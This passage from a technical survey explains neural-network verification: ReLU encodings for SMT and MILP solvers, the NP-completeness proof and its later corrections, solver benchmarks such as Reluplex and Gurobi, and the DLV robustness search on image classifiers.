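Two other common parts of image classifiers are easier to handle. Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values, which can be written with ReLUs because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, contains exponentials, but Cheng and colleagues show that a verifier can often leave it out. For example, one class is at least twice as probable as another exactly when its score before softmax is at least ln 2 (about 0.69) higher, which is a linear constraint.

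### Phases and linear programs

A ReLU with input z and output r is in its active phase when z ≥ 0 and r = z, and in its inactive phase when z ≤ 0 and r = 0. Ehlers lets a ReLU whose input is exactly zero count as either. This avoids strict inequalities such as z < 0, which standard linear programs do not allow.

Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, no "or" remains and the query is a linear program, which a solver can decide in polynomial time. Ehlers's description of this step probably contains a misprint. It constrains an active node's output to be at least its input, but the two should be equal. Under the printed constraint, a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 1 could output 0.5 when its input is 0, even with its phase fixed.

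The running network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations of phases. For x between −1 and 1, they are:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | y = x |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | y = −x |
| active | active | x = 0 | y = 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | y = 0 |

Both ReLUs can be active only if x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, which means x = 0. Likewise, both can be inactive only if x = 0.

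To check the claim that y stays below 1.5 on this range, an exact method adds y ≥ 1.5 to each of the four linear programs. None of them has a solution, because y is at most 1 in every row of the table, so the query is UNSAT and the claim is proved.

### The if-then-else encoding for SMT solvers

Nobody has to write out the combinations by hand. SMT solvers read a standard text format called SMT-LIB, in which each operator comes before its arguments. In the appendix to the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues encode a ReLU in one line (with x and y in place of z and r):

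```
(assert (= r (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))
```

Here "ite" means if-then-else. The line requires r to equal z if z ≥ 0, and to equal 0 otherwise. After declaring the variables, a user can enter the whole query about the running network as follows:

```
(assert (and (>= x (- 1)) (<= x 1)))
(assert (= r1 (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))
(assert (= r2 (ite (>= (- x) 0) (- x) 0)))
(assert (= y (+ r1 r2)))
(assert (>= y 1.5))
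```

The solver can turn each if-then-else into two clauses, "z < 0 or r = z" and "z ≥ 0 or r = 0". The Boolean variable for z ≥ 0 then represents the phase, so the SAT part of the solver searches over phases.

### The big-M encoding for MILP solvers

In a MILP, 0-1 variables switch between the phases. Katz and colleagues give each ReLU two of them, b_on and b_off, together with a large constant M. The equation b_on + b_off = 1 ensures that exactly one of them is 1. Five inequalities do the rest:

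| Constraint | Active (b_on = 1, b_off = 0) | Inactive (b_on = 0, b_off = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0 | z ≥ 0, because r = z | r = 0, because also r ≤ 0 |
| z − r − M × b_off ≤ 0 | z ≤ r | no restriction |
| z − r + M × b_off ≥ 0 | z ≥ r | no restriction |
| r − M × b_on ≤ 0 | no restriction | r ≤ 0 |
| z − M × b_on ≤ 0 | no restriction | z ≤ 0 |

In the active phase, the second and third rows give r = z. In the inactive phase, they only require z − r to lie between −M and M, which is always true if M is large enough. Without the last row, the solver could put a ReLU with a positive input in the inactive phase and set its output to 0.

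The paper says only that M is very large and can be regarded as infinity. In practice M is finite, and the encoding is exact only if every ReLU's input lies between −M and M. If M is 0.5 in the running network, with x between −1 and 1, the input x = 0.8 fits neither phase of ReLU(x), because the active phase requires z ≤ 0.5 and the inactive phase requires z ≤ 0. An M that is too small therefore makes the verifier unsound; here, the solver would answer UNSAT to the query y ≥ 0.6, although x = 0.8 gives y = 0.8.

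Cheng and colleagues find a safe value for M by running interval arithmetic through the network. This requires a bounded range for every input, but the if-then-else encoding does not. They want the smallest safe M because its size affects the solver's speed.

The second 0-1 variable is unnecessary, because b_off is always 1 − b_on. Bunel and colleagues use a shorter form, which they take from Tjeng and Tedrake. It has a single 0-1 variable δ and replaces M with a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the ReLU's input:

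r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u × δ, r ≤ z − l × (1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give r = z. With δ = 0, the first and third give r = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0.

If the bounds already settle a ReLU's phase, its 0-1 variable can go too.

### How many combinations there are

A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, an SMT solver using the if-then-else encoding has to split the query into a separate case for each combination. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Solving one linear program for each, at a billion per second, would take more than 10⁷³ years.

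Most of these combinations cannot occur, just as only two of the four in the running network cover more than a single point. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs and six hidden layers, which we assume have 50 ReLUs each. Each ReLU in the first layer changes phase along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries divide that space into at most about 2.4 million regions. Within each region, the inputs to the next layer's ReLUs are linear functions of the network's inputs, so each further layer can divide each region into at most about 2.4 million parts. The six layers together can therefore produce at most about 2 × 10³⁸ regions.

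This is a minute fraction of 2 × 10⁹⁰, but it is still far too many to check one by one.

### The NP-completeness proof

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so even a method that avoids the enumeration is unlikely to be fast on every network.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. A problem with both properties is NP-complete. Researchers usually prove that a new problem is NP-hard by reduction, which translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one.

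Katz and colleagues start from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses that each contain three variables or negated variables. They turn any such list into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network consists of small parts called gadgets:

- **Negation.** "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- **Disjunction.** A clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)). If all three are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If one is 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If all three are 1, the result is 1 − max(0, −2), which is also 1. The ReLU stops the result from rising above 1 when several values are true.
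- **Conjunction.** The network's output is the sum of the results for all n clauses, and the query requires this sum to be n.

Suppose the clauses are (p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r). If only p is true, both clauses equal 1 and the sum is 2, as required. If p and r are true and q is false, the second clause equals 0 and the sum is only 1.

The proof so far works only if every input is 0 or 1. A network's inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints can restrict them to the range from 0 to 1 but not to its two endpoints. Values in between can satisfy the network's constraints even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, p, q and r can form eight clauses, with each variable either negated or not. Every true-or-false assignment violates one of the eight. But if p, q and r are all 0.5, the values in every clause add up to 1.5, so every disjunction gadget returns 1 and the sum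 is 8, as if every clause were satisfied.

Katz and colleagues therefore add one more gadget for each input. It computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. According to the paper, this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1, the gadget returns these values:

| x | max(0, 0.1 − x) | max(0, x − 0.9) | Result |
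|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every result lies between 0 and 0.1, including the one for x = 0.5, so the constraint excludes nothing. The printed construction would classify the eight contradictory clauses as satisfiable.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange point out this mistake and show that it affects every ε up to ½. Raising the lower limit from 0 to ε/2 corrects it. In the example, the result must then be at least 0.05, which is true only for x ≤ 0.05 or x ≥ 0.95. Katz and colleagues made this correction in a later version of their paper.

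Sälzer and Lange offer a different gadget that needs no ε:

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

The two ReLUs compute the distance between x and ½, just as the network in the running example computes the distance between x and 0. The query requires ½ minus this distance to be 0, so x has to be exactly 0 or 1.

They also found a gap in the other half of the proof, the half meant to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues use the violating input as the certificate, but they do not show that a satisfiable query always has a solution short enough to check in polynomial time. If every solution had exponentially many digits, a computer could not read one in that time.

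Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases as the certificate, with one bit for each ReLU. Checking it means solving the linear program that remains once the phases are fixed. By a standard result, a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial length, so a short violating input does exist. The theorem was therefore correct, although neither half of its published proof was complete.

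### Hard cases and typical cases

The networks in the proof are artificial, and one might hope that some simple restriction makes verification easy. Sälzer and Lange show that several obvious ones do not. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the query only limits individual inputs and outputs. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

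(sum of the distances between each input and ½) − (sum of max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) over all clauses)

and the query asks whether the output can be n/2, with every input between 0 and 1. The distances add up to n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and every violated clause then reduces the output by 1. The problem also remains NP-hard if all weights and biases come from a set of just three numbers: zero, one positive and one negative.

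Sälzer and Lange correctly conclude that practical networks easily meet the conditions for NP-hardness, but each result concerns the worst case within a class of networks. The results show that a single hidden layer does not guarantee an easy query, though a network trained to steer aircraft or read digits may not resemble one translated from a 3-SAT formula.

Unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, NP-hardness rules out an exact verifier that runs in polynomial time on every query. It describes how running time grows as networks get larger without limit, so it gives no minimum time for any particular network and property. Even in the worst case, it does not imply that a solver has to visit all 2ⁿ combinations. Most computer scientists also expect that some UNSAT queries have no short proof of any kind, in which case some true properties would take very long to prove with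 any method.

The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many linear nodes the network has. Only unstable ReLUs count towards this limit, so a robustness query that leaves 20 ReLUs unstable requires at most about a million linear programs, even in a network with thousands of ReLUs.

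Splitting on one ReLU can also tighten the bounds on others enough to fix their phases. When Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the phases of all the rest. For 300 ReLUs, that means about 30 splits in a row, which gives a search tree with at most about a billion branches.

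## Why general-purpose solvers timed out

An existing solver given either the if-then-else or the big-M encoding will eventually decide the query. Katz et al. and Ehlers both tried this in 2017 and found that it usually took too long. Neither designed an experiment to find out why, but their measurements rule out some explanations, and later work on MILP encodings tests another.

### Eight queries about aircraft networks

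Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSAT) and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs and MILPs. They picked two of the ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight queries, each asking whether one particular output can reach a given constant. The answer was SAT every time. Each solver had four hours per query, and a dash means that it did not finish (times in seconds):

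| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSAT | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

According to its logs, Gurobi quickly answered every query that needed no case split and timed out on the rest. The two queries that Yices and MathSAT solved were among the three that Gurobi answered in a second, so they were probably easy.

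Reluplex solved all eight queries, but eight queries on two networks are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the result would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that Reluplex solves at least 69 per cent of such queries within the time limit. All eight queries were also SAT, so none required a proof that no solution exists, and running the networks on random inputs might have found some of the solutions.

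### Five hundred queries about vehicle collisions

Ehlers ran more queries on a smaller network. The network predicts from six numbers whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has 40 linear nodes, a layer of max-pooling nodes and 21 ReLUs. For each of 100 examples, Ehlers searched for the largest radius, up to 0.05, within which the prediction stays the same. Each search halved the range five times, producing 500 robustness queries in total, probably a mixture of SAT and UNSAT. The time limit was one hour.

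Yices and Gurobi were too slow for practical use, and Z3 was much worse than Yices. Ehlers then used Planet, his own verifier, to compute linear constraints that enclose the behaviour of every ReLU and max-pooling node, and added them to the encodings. These constraints exclude no real solutions, so they cannot change an answer, but they made both solvers faster. From slowest to fastest, the order was:

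1. Gurobi alone
2. Yices alone
3. Yices with the added constraints
4. Planet
5. Gurobi with the added constraints

Gurobi's lead over Planet was small and did not hold for every query. Still, Gurobi went from last place to first, even though its times include the time Planet needed to compute the constraints.

### The number of case splits

Kuper and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that every ReLU adds an "or" (it is either active or inactive), so the search space grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Gurobi's logs are consistent with this, since Gurobi failed at the case splits.

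But the number of possible phase combinations cannot fully explain the timeouts. If the 40 linear nodes in the collision network feed ten max-pooling nodes with four inputs each, the network has about 2 trillion combinations. An ACAS Xu network has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, yet the solvers were too slow on both. Ehlers's constraints then made the collision queries manageable without removing any nodes. Reluplex also splits cases, but it solved all eight aircraft queries. A full explanation must also show why the other solvers had to work through so many of the combinations.

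### Exact arithmetic

SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators can become very long. Katz and colleagues attribute part of the solvers' poor results to this and to their lack of direct support for ReLUs. They estimate that exact arithmetic is slower by a factor of ten or more, and a large network can require millions of pivots.

Gurobi failed on five of the eight queries even though it uses floating-point arithmetic. On the collision queries, it was slower than Yices until it had the extra constraints, even though Yices uses exact arithmetic. The SMT solvers also differed greatly in speed. MathSAT took 2,040 seconds on a query that Yices answered in one second.

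Even a tenfold slowdown would not explain the timeouts. At a tenth of its speed, Reluplex would have needed about 16 minutes for its slowest query and no more than 90 seconds for any of the others. Exact arithmetic would have to slow it by a factor of about 155 on the slowest query, and at least 1,600 on the rest, to push it past four hours. Fractions can grow long enough to cause such a slowdown, but neither study measured the effect. Ehlers says only that exact arithmetic skews the comparison with Yices slightly.

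### Propagation designed for ReLUs

A general-purpose solver receives a ReLU as a weighted sum and some clauses or inequalities, not as a unit, so nothing directs it to look for bounds that would settle the phase. According to Katz and colleagues, simplex implementations often derive new bounds sparingly because doing so takes time. Reluplex derives them after every pivot, since one new bound can make a case split unnecessary.

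This probably helped Reluplex, but the collision queries show that a solver can work without it. Planet propagates bounds through the network after each guess, using a method designed for neural networks, yet Gurobi beat it in most cases once Gurobi had the added constraints. Those constraints had to be computed from the structure of the network, which Planet did in this experiment. Knowledge of ReLUs was therefore necessary, but it could be supplied through constraints instead of being built into the solver.

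### Weak relaxations

A MILP solver can discard a whole branch without splitting further if the branch has no solution even when the 0-1 variables are allowed to be fractions. Cheng and colleagues point out that a large M makes this relaxation weak.

Suppose that a ReLU's input z is 0, so its output r should be 0 too. In the big-M encoding that Katz and colleagues used, the upper limits on r are then

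r ≤ M × b_off and r ≤ M × b_on, where b_on + b_off = 1

If both variables are 0.5, r can be as large as M/2, so the relaxed encoding allows an output of 500 when M = 1,000 but only 0.5 when M = 1. For other inputs z between −M and M, the largest output it allows is (z + M)/2.

The effect on a proof can be drastic. In the running network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), let x lie between −1 and 1 and ask whether y can reach 1.5. The value M = 1 is safe here, because neither ReLU's input leaves that range. The relaxed encoding then limits y to

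(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The relaxed problem has no solution, so a single linear program proves the query UNSAT. With M = 1,000, the same sum can reach 1,000, so the solver has to split. After it fixes ReLU(x) in its active phase, the other ReLU can still contribute up to 500, so the solver finds the contradiction only after fixing both.

In a network with 300 ReLUs and a huge M, a few undecided ReLUs can let the relaxed output reach almost any value. The solver can then discard few branches until it has fixed nearly all the phases, so its search approaches the worst case of 2ⁿ branches. An SMT solver with the plain if-then-else encoding has a similar problem. Until it guesses a ReLU's phase, its theory solver may have no constraint linking r to z, as if M were infinite.

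A very large M can also produce wrong answers, because MILP solvers treat values very close to 0 as 0. If the tolerance is 0.00001 and M is a million, a ReLU that counts as inactive can still output 10.

Ehlers's experiment is good evidence for this explanation, because only the constraints changed while the solver and the queries stayed the same. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that the shorter MILP encoding, which replaces M with a lower bound l and an upper bound u, relaxes to the same ReLU constraints as Ehlers's. However, better bounds also settle the phases of some ReLUs outright, and Ehlers's experiment does not separate this effect from that of the tighter relaxation.

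Reluplex's results are a reason for caution about blaming the timeouts on weak relaxations. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Reluplex's relaxation is looser than Planet's, yet it solved all eight aircraft queries. A solver can answer a SAT query by finding a solution early, without proving that any branch is empty. Weak relaxations therefore explain failed proofs better than they explain failed searches for a counterexample.

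### Cheng and colleagues' bounds

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways of choosing M in 2017, using CPLEX, another commercial MILP solver. They ran 20 robustness queries, each about one handwritten digit, on networks with 100 or 200 hidden nodes. The time limit was one hour:

| How they chose M | Time-outs, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 for every ReLU | 8 |
| Interval arithmetic | 7 |
| Small MILPs over several layers, with early layers first in the search | 2 |

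Interval arithmetic made surprisingly little difference. Five queries took more than a minute with both of the first two methods, and interval arithmetic made one faster and four slower. This is probably partly because interval bounds become loose after a few layers. CPLEX may also have reduced the M of 10,000 itself before searching, as MILP solvers often can. If so, a careless choice of M does less harm than the example with 1,000 suggests, and the quality of the bounds matters more.

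The third method did much better. For each ReLU, it solves a small MILP over only a few preceding layers to find how large the node's value can become. It also makes CPLEX branch on the early layers first, because their phases influence all the later ones. Cheng and colleagues tested these two changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown. They reported a speed-up of about two orders of magnitude from their encodings. The largest speed-up in these results is at least 66-fold, from more than an hour to 54 seconds.

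The gains were almost entirely in proofs. Compared with interval arithmetic, the third method was faster on 10 of the 12 UNSAT queries, including five that timed out with interval arithmetic. It was slower on all six SAT queries. One slowed from 0.3 seconds to more than five minutes, and another from about four minutes to 53 minutes. The remaining two queries timed out with every method. Cheng and colleagues consider slowdowns on easy queries a minor issue because they aim to handle difficult ones. But the aircraft queries that Gurobi failed to solve were all SAT, so better bounds might not have helped it there.

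### Tjeng and colleagues' bounds

Tjeng and colleagues extended the idea using Gurobi. They gave each ReLU its own lower bound l and upper bound u instead of a symmetric range from −M to M. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −10 and 0.1, a symmetric encoding needs M = 10, and its relaxation allows an output of 5 when the input is 0. With separate bounds, the relaxation allows an output of at most −l × u/(u − l), or about 0.1, for the same input.

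Tjeng and colleagues also compute the bounds only for the neighbourhood in the query, not for every possible image. They save time by starting with interval arithmetic and solving linear programs only for ReLUs whose phase is still undecided, since tighter bounds on ReLUs already decided would not help. Cheng and colleagues write that their small MILPs give correct bounds only when the solver finishes them. Tjeng and colleagues disagree, noting that a MILP solver keeps a valid upper limit on the maximum throughout its search, so a user can stop it early and use that limit.

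The 2019 revision of the paper measures what each of these choices contributes. The test network had 4,804 ReLUs and special training to make it robust, and the queries allowed each pixel of an MNIST digit to change by up to 0.1:

| Version | Mean time per image | Mean number of linear programs in the search | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 seconds | 1.9 | none |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.8 seconds | 1.9 | none |
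| Bounds for all possible images | 58 seconds | 650 | 0.5% |
| Symmetric range for each ReLU | 4,598 seconds | 1,279 | 3% |

The time in the third row excludes about an hour of preparation that Tjeng and colleagues had to do only once. In the last row, most of the time went into computing bounds, but the search also slowed from 0.08 to 133 seconds. This M was already as small as a symmetric range permits, so even a moderately loose M slows the search considerably.

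With the full method, Gurobi answered more than 95 per cent of the digit queries on this network without branching, because the bounds were good enough. It had also been quick on aircraft queries that needed no case splits.

Tjeng and colleagues could therefore determine that exactly 4.38 per cent of the test images have an adversarial example within the radius. A strong attack had found adversarial examples for 4.11 per cent, and the best earlier proof had shown only that the share was at most 5.82 per cent. Checking the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

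The total number of ReLUs was a poor guide to the time required. A second network with the same 4,804 ReLUs but different training took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. On average, 546 of its ReLUs were unstable, compared with 121 in the first. The time also depends on how many rival labels the bounds alone can rule out. Two other networks each had about 300 unstable ReLUs, but the one with 48,064 ReLUs in total took 46 seconds per image and the one with 500 took 312. The bounds ruled out almost seven of the ten digits on average in the faster network and none in the slower one.

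The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs. Verification took 15 seconds per image and timed out on 0.31 per cent of images. These results are less impressive because the network misclassifies 73 per cent of ordinary test images.

Tjeng and colleagues also report that their method, which uses a general-purpose solver, finds the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, a specialised solver that had beaten the general-purpose one in 2017. They took Reluplex's times from another paper, so the hardware may have differed, but this is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

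### How much of the failure lay in the encodings

MILP solvers probably timed out mostly because of how the networks were encoded. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi 7.5.2, only slightly newer than the version 7.02 that Ehlers used, so improvements in the solver cannot explain much of the difference in speed. Replacing Gurobi with GLPK, the free solver on which both Reluplex and Planet are built, made verification about ten times slower and caused time-outs on almost 4 per cent of images. Keeping Gurobi but using a symmetric range for each ReLU's input made it about 1,300 times slower.

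For SMT solvers, more of the problem was in the solvers themselves. Yices was still slower than Planet even when it was given Planet's constraints. Exact arithmetic may be one reason. Ehlers suggests that another is how SMT solvers derive conflict clauses. When some guessed phases cannot all hold together, an SMT solver typically uses a quick method to find which of them cause the conflict. This method seems to work poorly when there are many constraints that hold whatever the phases are. Planet uses a slower method that produces much shorter conflict clauses.

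How much each cause contributed is least certain for the eight aircraft queries. Rerunning them in Gurobi with computed bounds would test this, but Ehlers used other networks, and Tjeng and colleagues verified only image classifiers. The result is hard to predict. The image queries concern a small neighbourhood of one input, which keeps the bounds tight. Katz and colleagues describe the aircraft queries only as a limit on one output. If the inputs could vary over their whole range, the bounds would have been much looser and many more ReLUs unstable.

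Solvers still timed out on some queries even with better encodings. Ehlers looked for an image that a digit network scores as a 2 by a margin of at least 35 over every other digit. Neither Planet nor Gurobi with the added constraints found an answer in four hours. On the 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues' method timed out after 20 minutes on 16 per cent of images, partly because many of the network's weights were close to zero. When the researchers set the smallest 80 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 25 per cent in the second to exactly zero, and rescaled the rest, time-outs fell to 3 per cent, while the error on ordinary test images rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent.

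## DLV: searching a discretised neighbourhood layer by layer

Huang and colleagues published DLV (Deep Learning Verification) in October 2016 and presented a revised version at a verification conference in 2017. DLV uses Z3, the solver that timed out on all eight aircraft queries, but its developers ran it on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It can handle a network this large because it chooses a finite set of points around an image, runs the network on them and looks for a change of label, rather than giving Z3 the whole network as one set of constraints. However, it can miss a violation that lies between those points.

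### Regions, manipulations and ladders

DLV checks local robustness in a neighbourhood that can be in the input or in a hidden layer. The values that a layer takes for one input form a vector, which Huang and colleagues call an activation. A region is a set of activations around it, in practice a box. The network is safe for a region if every activation in it leads to the same output label.

DLV assumes that a person would give the whole region one label. *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* points out that this assumption is hard to apply in a hidden layer, where a person would see only a list of numbers.

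A manipulation turns one activation into another. DLV uses simple manipulations that add a fixed step to some entries, subtract it from others and leave the rest unchanged. An activation with two entries has eight manipulations, because each entry can go up, go down or stay the same, and at least one has to change. Applying manipulations repeatedly produces a grid of points around the original activation. If n entries can change by up to m steps in either direction, the grid has (2m + 1)ⁿ points.

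A ladder is a chain of grid points, each one manipulation away from the next, that ends when another manipulation would leave the region. Huang and colleagues call a network safe with respect to a set of manipulations if the label never changes along any ladder. The ladders must include every manipulation at every point, and the boxes between neighbouring points must cover the whole region. An exhaustive search of the ladders therefore tests every grid point, but not the activations inside the boxes.

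### What lies between the grid points

The running network, y = |x|, shows what can go wrong. Suppose that it labels an input "large" when y is at least 0.1 and "small" otherwise, and that every input between −0.5 and 1.5 ought to be "large". DLV starts from x₀ = 0.5 with a step of 1, so the grid has three points:

| Grid point | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | large |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | large |
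| 1.5 | 1.5 | large |

The label never changes, so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations. But the network labels every x between −0.1 and 0.1 "small", and this interval lies between two grid points. A step of 0.5 would find the error, because the grid would include 0. A smaller step of one third would miss it again, because the nearest grid points would be about −0.17 and 0.17.

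Assuming that all manipulations are minimal excludes this case. A manipulation is minimal if every activation in the box between its two ends has the same label as at least one of the ends. Subtracting 1 from 0.5 is not minimal, because 0 is "small" while 0.5 and −0.5 are both "large". Huang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, safety on the grid implies safety for the whole region. Their guarantee that DLV finds any existing misclassification depends on the same assumption.

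The condition that manipulations be minimal is almost as hard to establish as safety itself. If all grid points have the same label, the manipulations are minimal only if no other label occurs between those points, which is what the user wanted to prove. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is not practical, and write that checking whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable for a large network.

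Huang and colleagues justify the grid by pointing out that digital images are discrete. An 8-bit pixel has only 256 levels, so a grid with a step of one level contains every image that can occur in the region. An exhaustive search of the input layer would be exact for such images. But if each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can go up or down by one level, the grid has 3⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10³⁷⁴. Huang and colleagues call exploration in unit steps impractical. The argument is weaker in a hidden layer, where their main image experiments start, because the activations that real images produce do not form an even grid.

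Their own demonstration contains a miss of this kind. They trained a small network, with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, to classify points as above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), they let each coordinate change by up to 1 in steps of 1, which gives nine grid points. The region contains both labels, but all nine grid points have the same one, so the network counts as safe with respect to the manipulations.

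### From one layer to the next

DLV found the missed change of label in the first hidden layer, where it varied two of the 20 nodes. By design, when a search finds no change of label, DLV reports that the network is safe for that layer's region and manipulations, then searches the next layer with a new region and a new grid. It stops when it finds a misclassification or reaches the output.

Two conditions connect the layers. Mapping the deeper layer's region back to the earlier layer must give at least all the activations in the earlier region. Every manipulation in the earlier layer must also be refinable into a sequence of manipulations in the deeper layer that has the same effect. Huang and colleagues prove that under these conditions, safety on the deeper layer's grid implies safety on the earlier layer's grid. Concluding that the whole continuous region is safe also requires the manipulations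 to be minimal.

In the running example, the hidden layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so it maps 0.5 to (0.5, 0) and −0.5 to (0, 0.5). With a step of 0.5 in the hidden layer, the grid also includes (0, 0). The input 0 produces this activation and has the label "small", so the deeper search finds the error that the first one missed.

The same grid includes (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces because the two ReLUs cannot both be positive. If the label changed at such a point, it would be a spurious counterexample, like those that NeVer's abstract network produced. DLV therefore has to find an input that produces each hidden activation before it can rely on the label.

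### What Z3 has to decide

Z3 does not have to prove anything about the network's final output, but one of its tasks is to check that the deeper grid refines the shallower one. For every activation in the earlier region and every manipulation of it, the deeper layer must have a sequence of at most h manipulations that meets two conditions. The result of the earlier manipulation must lie in the box between two successive points of the sequence, and these points must be at most ε apart. DLV adjusts the step size, the number of steps and h until the check passes.

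This is weaker than the condition in the theorem, because the result only has to lie inside a box, not on a grid point. In the running example, a step of 0.3 in the hidden layer can satisfy the weaker condition if ε is 1. The activation (0, 0.5) then lies in the box between (0.2, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.6). But the grid no longer includes (0, 0). Among the grid points that an input can produce, the smallest output is 0.2, so the deeper search would miss the error too.

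DLV also uses Z3 to help find inputs that produce given hidden activations. It works backwards through the layers, looking for values in the preceding layer's region that produce the current layer's values. Z3 solves this for piecewise linear functions, while for a sigmoid DLV computes the inverse. If no such values exist, DLV discards the point. Otherwise it runs the network on the input it found. Several inputs may produce the same activation, but they all get the same label, because the later layers depend only on that activation.

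### How DLV limits the search

For image classifiers, even the grid is far too large to search, so DLV first limits how many entries can change. In the starting layer, it selects the entries whose values are furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that they carry the most explicit information, and keeps the rest fixed.

DLV then divides the selected entries into groups, called features, and searches one group at a time. This is justified only if the features are independent of each other. If 150 entries can each go up, go down or stay the same, the grid has about 4 × 10⁷¹ points. Dividing the entries into 30 groups of five leaves 243 combinations per group, or 7,290 in total. Changes accumulate as DLV moves from group to group, but a single-path search follows one order and so tests very few of the combinations across groups. A multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample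 different orders.

### Results on image classifiers

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop. In the experiments below, each selected entry could change by 1 in either direction:

| Network | Size | Entries that could change | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 600,810 parameters | 150 | for most digits, within several minutes each |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1,250,858 parameters | 500 | in seconds to 20 minutes each |
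| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 classes | 1,000 | in seconds to about 20 minutes each |
| VGG16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138,357,544 parameters | 20,000 | for some images |

Some of the errors DLV found would matter on a road. DLV took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with 79 per cent confidence. It took only seconds to alter a speed limit sign of 80 so that the network classified it as 30, with 99 per cent confidence. On VGG16, it changed 6,346 entries of the second layer, and the network classified a street sign as a bird house.

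DLV did not verify any of these large networks over the full neighbourhood of an image, so its "safe" results are much weaker than the sizes of the networks suggest. It reported VGG16 safe for another street sign when up to 20,000 of the layer's 3,211,264 entries could change, which left more than 99 per cent fixed. On MNIST, it reported safety in every layer it checked when up to 40 of the first hidden layer's 21,632 entries could change. For some digits, fewer than 30 changes were enough to alter the label.

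The verdict also depends heavily on how many entries the user selects. For one CIFAR-10 image, DLV found no change of label with up to 125 entries, but with 145 it found a change to "truck".

A comparison on 500 MNIST digits shows that a failed search by DLV does not rule out a nearby adversarial example. DLV found adversarial examples for 52.3 per cent of the digits with up to 75 entries, and for 98 per cent with up to 450. JSMA, an attack that chooses pixels by their estimated influence on the label, succeeded on 92 per cent in the weaker of its two settings. For at least 39 per cent of the digits, therefore, JSMA found an adversarial example and DLV with 75 entries did not. JSMA's examples were also closer to the originals, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.11 against 0.19. They may lie outside the regions DLV searched, so they do not contradict its verdicts, but those verdicts would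 mislead a user who wants to know whether an image has any nearby adversarial example.

### Whether DLV is exact

Katz and colleagues object that a "safe" verdict from DLV holds only if the finite sets of points correctly represent the continuous regions. They write that Reluplex can guarantee that there are "no irregularities hiding between the discrete points".

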